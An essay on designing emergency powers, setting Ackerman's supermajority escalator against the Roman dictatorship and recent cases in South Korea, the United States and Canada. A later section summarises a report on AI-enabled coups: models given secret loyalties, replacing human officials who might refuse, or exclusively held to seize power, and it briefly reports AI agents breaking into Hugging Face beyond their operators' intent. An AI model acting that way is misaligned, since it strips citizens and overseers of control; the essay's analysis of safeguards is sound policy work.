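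The law professors Sanford Levinson and Jack Balkin think power mostly accumulates in less dramatic ways. *Constitutional Dictatorship* (2010) defines its title term as a system, or part of one, in which a person or institution can make binding decisions and carry them out without timely legal checks. The American version usually begins when a president announces a crisis and Congress grants new powers at his request. Congress rarely repeals these powers, and later presidents use them in very different situations. Power also spreads to agencies and officials with their own expertise, which the article calls "distributed dictatorships". Its examples are the Federal Reserve's response to the financial crisis and the quarantine powers of the Centers for Disease Control.

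The escalator barely affects this kind of growth, because it applies only to votes on a declared emergency. It would help to add a rule that any unit or database created under an emergency closes when the emergency ends, unless the legislature re-establishes it by ordinary law. The government would lose some expertise it might need again, and officials could keep copies of the data, but the legislature would at least have to decide openly whether to keep the apparatus.

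### The Roman alternative

Ancient Rome had a different way to discourage false emergencies. A consul appointed the dictator but could not choose himself, and the dictator outranked both consuls for up to six months. Declaring an emergency therefore reduced the consuls' power, which gave them good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator had the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war. Ackerman adds that no dictator used his powers to name another at the end of his term.

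Ackerman admired the Roman dictatorship but thought it would not work today. Rome's consuls were aristocrats who held office for a single year, whereas modern leaders are professional politicians who have spent their careers trying to reach the top. Voters choose the most experienced of them to lead, and Ackerman thought it would be strange to replace that person "just when the going got roughest". In his view, a country lucky enough to have a Winston Churchill should not push him aside for fear that he might become a dictator. According to Lebovitz's *Dictatorship in the American Founding*, the American founders reached a similar conclusion. They tried Roman-style emergency government during the Revolutionary War, then left it out of the Constitution, mainly because they thought it unsuited to modern statecraft.

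Levinson and Balkin think more of the Roman model is worth recovering. It separated the institution that declared the emergency from the person who used the powers, and they contrast this with the United States, where the president usually announces the crisis that enlarges his own authority. They argue that a republic must design the structure of emergency power in advance, even though it cannot foresee the emergencies. In an earlier blog post, *Our Constitution Gives Us the Worst of Both Worlds*, Levinson (2008) called the president a de facto "constitutional dictator" in some areas, particularly military and foreign policy. Ackerman's escalator would do little in these areas.

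The criticism applies to Ackerman's design during the unilateral window, when the president both declares the emergency and uses the powers. Ackerman's objection to replacing the leader is sound, but a country can separate the two roles and keep the same leader. A small cross-party committee could declare the emergency at the president's request, or an independent technical body could confirm the facts in an AI crisis. Separating the roles would achieve little if the president's allies ran the committee or body, since according to Levinson and Balkin, Congress has usually given presidents what they asked for.

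It is also uncertain how much Rome's formal rules achieved. According to the abstract in *van den Berge on Roman Dictatorship* (2024), informal restraints controlled the dictators, contrary to common belief. The office's later history fits this view. Sulla became dictator with no time limit in 82 BC, after his army had taken Rome, and Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. By then many soldiers looked to their general rather than the Senate for land and rewards, and the old six-month limit could not restrain a man whose army would follow him against the state.

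### When the president loses the vote and stays

Ackerman's last defence also depends on whom the people who work for the state will follow. He imagines a president who is still very popular but has failed to win the 80 percent he needs. The president tells the country he cannot let a small minority sabotage the national interest, and he declares that the emergency continues.

Ackerman mostly keeps judges out of the first decision, but at this point he expects them to rule on whether the emergency has legally ended. After a ruling against him, the president could no longer claim to be resisting a few minority politicians, because he would also be defying the courts and, with them, the whole constitutional order. Ackerman thinks this prospect would deter much reckless behavior, but not all of it.

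If the president carries on, the courts begin hearing habeas petitions at once, as the emergency constitution requires. Each petition calls for a particular official to bring a particular prisoner before a judge, so officials throughout the country have to decide whether they are loyal "to the usurper or to the constitution". Ackerman expects at least some of them to hand over their prisoners, which would force the president to take further extraordinary measures, this time against his own officials. This might provoke a popular movement in defense of the constitution, "or it may not", and Ackerman admits that the country will have to decide in the end.

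Ackerman thinks the vote count would help the judges. Everyone could see that the vote was 75 to 25 when the law required 80 to 20, so the judges would not need complicated legal arguments to justify their ruling. A clear number also helps officials act together. A guard who refuses an order alone may lose his job or his freedom, but he is fairly safe if thousands refuse at once, so he needs some reason to expect that others will also see the order as illegal. A televised vote is a much better signal of this than a long judgment on the meaning of "emergency".

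The 75 votes also help the president, who can say that three quarters of the Senate supports him. Congress could not realistically remove him, since conviction in an impeachment trial takes 67 senators and only 25 voted against him. If the escalator is an ordinary statute, he might not need to defy it, because his supporters could try to repeal it. Open defiance is more likely if the escalator is in the constitution, or if the president has too few votes to change the rules.

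South Korea came close to testing this defence in December 2024. Its constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of all members of the National Assembly demands it. The Assembly's vote that night clearly met this requirement, but President Yoon Suk Yeol took more than three hours to announce that he would comply. His martial law decree had banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag members out of the chamber and that he had not obeyed. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

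In an older American case, the officials obeyed the president. In May 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney issued a writ of habeas corpus for John Merryman, whom the army was holding at Fort McHenry in Baltimore. The general in charge refused to produce Merryman, soldiers turned away the marshal Taney sent after the general, and Lincoln did not back down. But Congress had not voted on the suspension, and lawyers could argue about whether the president could suspend habeas corpus alone, so the officers had no clear sign that their orders were unlawful.

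Ackerman's defence also assumes that openly defying a court still damages a politician. A review of a later book by Levinson and Balkin, *A Republic, If We Can Keep It*, reports Balkin's view that a constitutional crisis has arrived when politicians stop saying that they will comply with the law and court orders. By that test, he thought the United States was not yet in one, but Levinson believed that a "constitutional dictatorship" by the president had already begun. If Levinson was right, Ackerman's deterrent was weaker than in 2004.

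### If orders no longer need people

Defences like Ackerman's rely on a would-be ruler needing other people's cooperation. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argue that AI could remove that need. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and enough refusals could stop him. If AI systems can do that work, a small group or even one person might seize power without those people.

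The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to him instead of to the law. Someone with access to their development could give the systems secret loyalties. Or a few people could have sole use of the most capable systems, which could help them plan a takeover, develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Ackerman's defence depends heavily on how many officials a president needs to carry out illegal orders. Suppose each official has a 1 percent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that everyone obeys is about 90 percent with 10 officials, 37 percent with 100 and less than 0.01 percent with 1,000. The true figures would be different, because real officials watch each other and a president can dismiss a few who refuse. But if AI reduces the number of people he needs from thousands to dozens,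 he can choose each of them for loyalty.

AI systems could refuse as well, but a thousand copies of the same model with the same instructions would probably all make the same decision. That could make refusal more reliable than it is among people, if the developer has trained the model to reject unlawful orders and nobody can change the training. It could also remove refusal completely if one person can rewrite the instructions. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 went beyond what their operators intended, but accidental disobedience would not protect against a usurper.

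Ackerman's defence would still partly work while prisons need human guards and cities human police. Officials could also refuse to install or repair the machines. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that developers build in rules against helping with coups, check models for secret loyalties and avoid giving any small group sole access to the strongest systems. The table applies similar ideas to an emergency that has legally ended.

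| What people do now | What could replace it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and clerks release prisoners when the authority to hold them lapses | Access to custody and surveillance systems expires unless the legislature's clerk certifies a renewal | The executive controls the buildings and machines and could run a copy |
| Officers refuse unlawful orders | AI systems reject orders that depend on a lapsed emergency | Anyone who can change their instructions can remove the rule |
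| Staff notice a plot and report it | A court and the opposition-led committees can read the systems' records | The records may be too long to check without AI they can trust |
| Many separate units have to cooperate | Several suppliers, none of which answers to a single official | Higher costs and slower coordination in a real crisis |

An AI system cannot easily determine whether a country faces "rebellion", but it can check whether a vote of 75 percent falls short of a required 80 percent. AI systems could therefore apply the expiry rules in the table automatically, if they received the result from someone outside the executive. It would also help to require the opposition-led committee's approval before the government changes the instructions of AI systems used by the police and the army during an emergency. That rule could delay an urgent repair, so the committee would have to be available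 at all hours.

Emergency powers over AI could create the exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. A president who can shut down every advanced model except the one his own agencies use would gain that access lawfully, and the first vote on the emergency may come a week later. The power to switch a system off should therefore not include the power to run it. Any shutdown that covers several companies should also cover the government's own use of comparable systems, except for defensive work that the committee approves. Security agencies would strongly resist this rule, and they might be right to do so during a serious cyberattack.

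### The danger of having no lawful power

Some evidence supports the conclusion that a democracy should not create emergency powers at all. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), the political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that a democracy was 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency than without one. Part of the link may come from the crises themselves, which could damage democracy whatever the law says. The study also did not compare countries that have a law limiting emergencies with countries that don't.

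Leaders who lack a limited emergency power still respond to attacks, as the Bush administration did when it claimed wartime authority and held José Padilla in military custody for more than three years. A framework statute might not have prevented that claim, but it would have given the courts a specific rule to use against it.

Canada has used both kinds of law. When separatists in Quebec kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister in 1970, the government invoked the War Measures Act, which let the cabinet declare an emergency without a time limit. The police arrested almost 500 people and charged 62. In 1988 Parliament replaced the act with the Emergencies Act, which requires parliamentary approval, allows either house to end an emergency and provides for an inquiry afterwards. The government first used it against the Ottawa protest of 2022, and then faced both an inquiry and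 the court ruling against it. The 1970 crisis was more violent, so the comparison is not a fair test, but emergencies did not become common after a limited law replaced a nearly unlimited one.

This evidence supports a limited law in countries where courts can rule against the government and the government obeys. Where a governing party already controls the courts and the police, a new detention power would probably do more harm than the escalator could undo.

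Having no law could be especially risky in an AI crisis. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state, and a government with no power to shut down a system might be unable to stop a company from using it to seize control. A president could also privately agree with a company to use its strongest model, with no declaration, public record or date on which anyone had to vote. A narrow law would at least give legislators and judges something to enforce against both the president and the company. It would have to be in place before AI systems could do most of the work of soldiers and officials, because after that there might be nobody left who could make a president or a company obey it.
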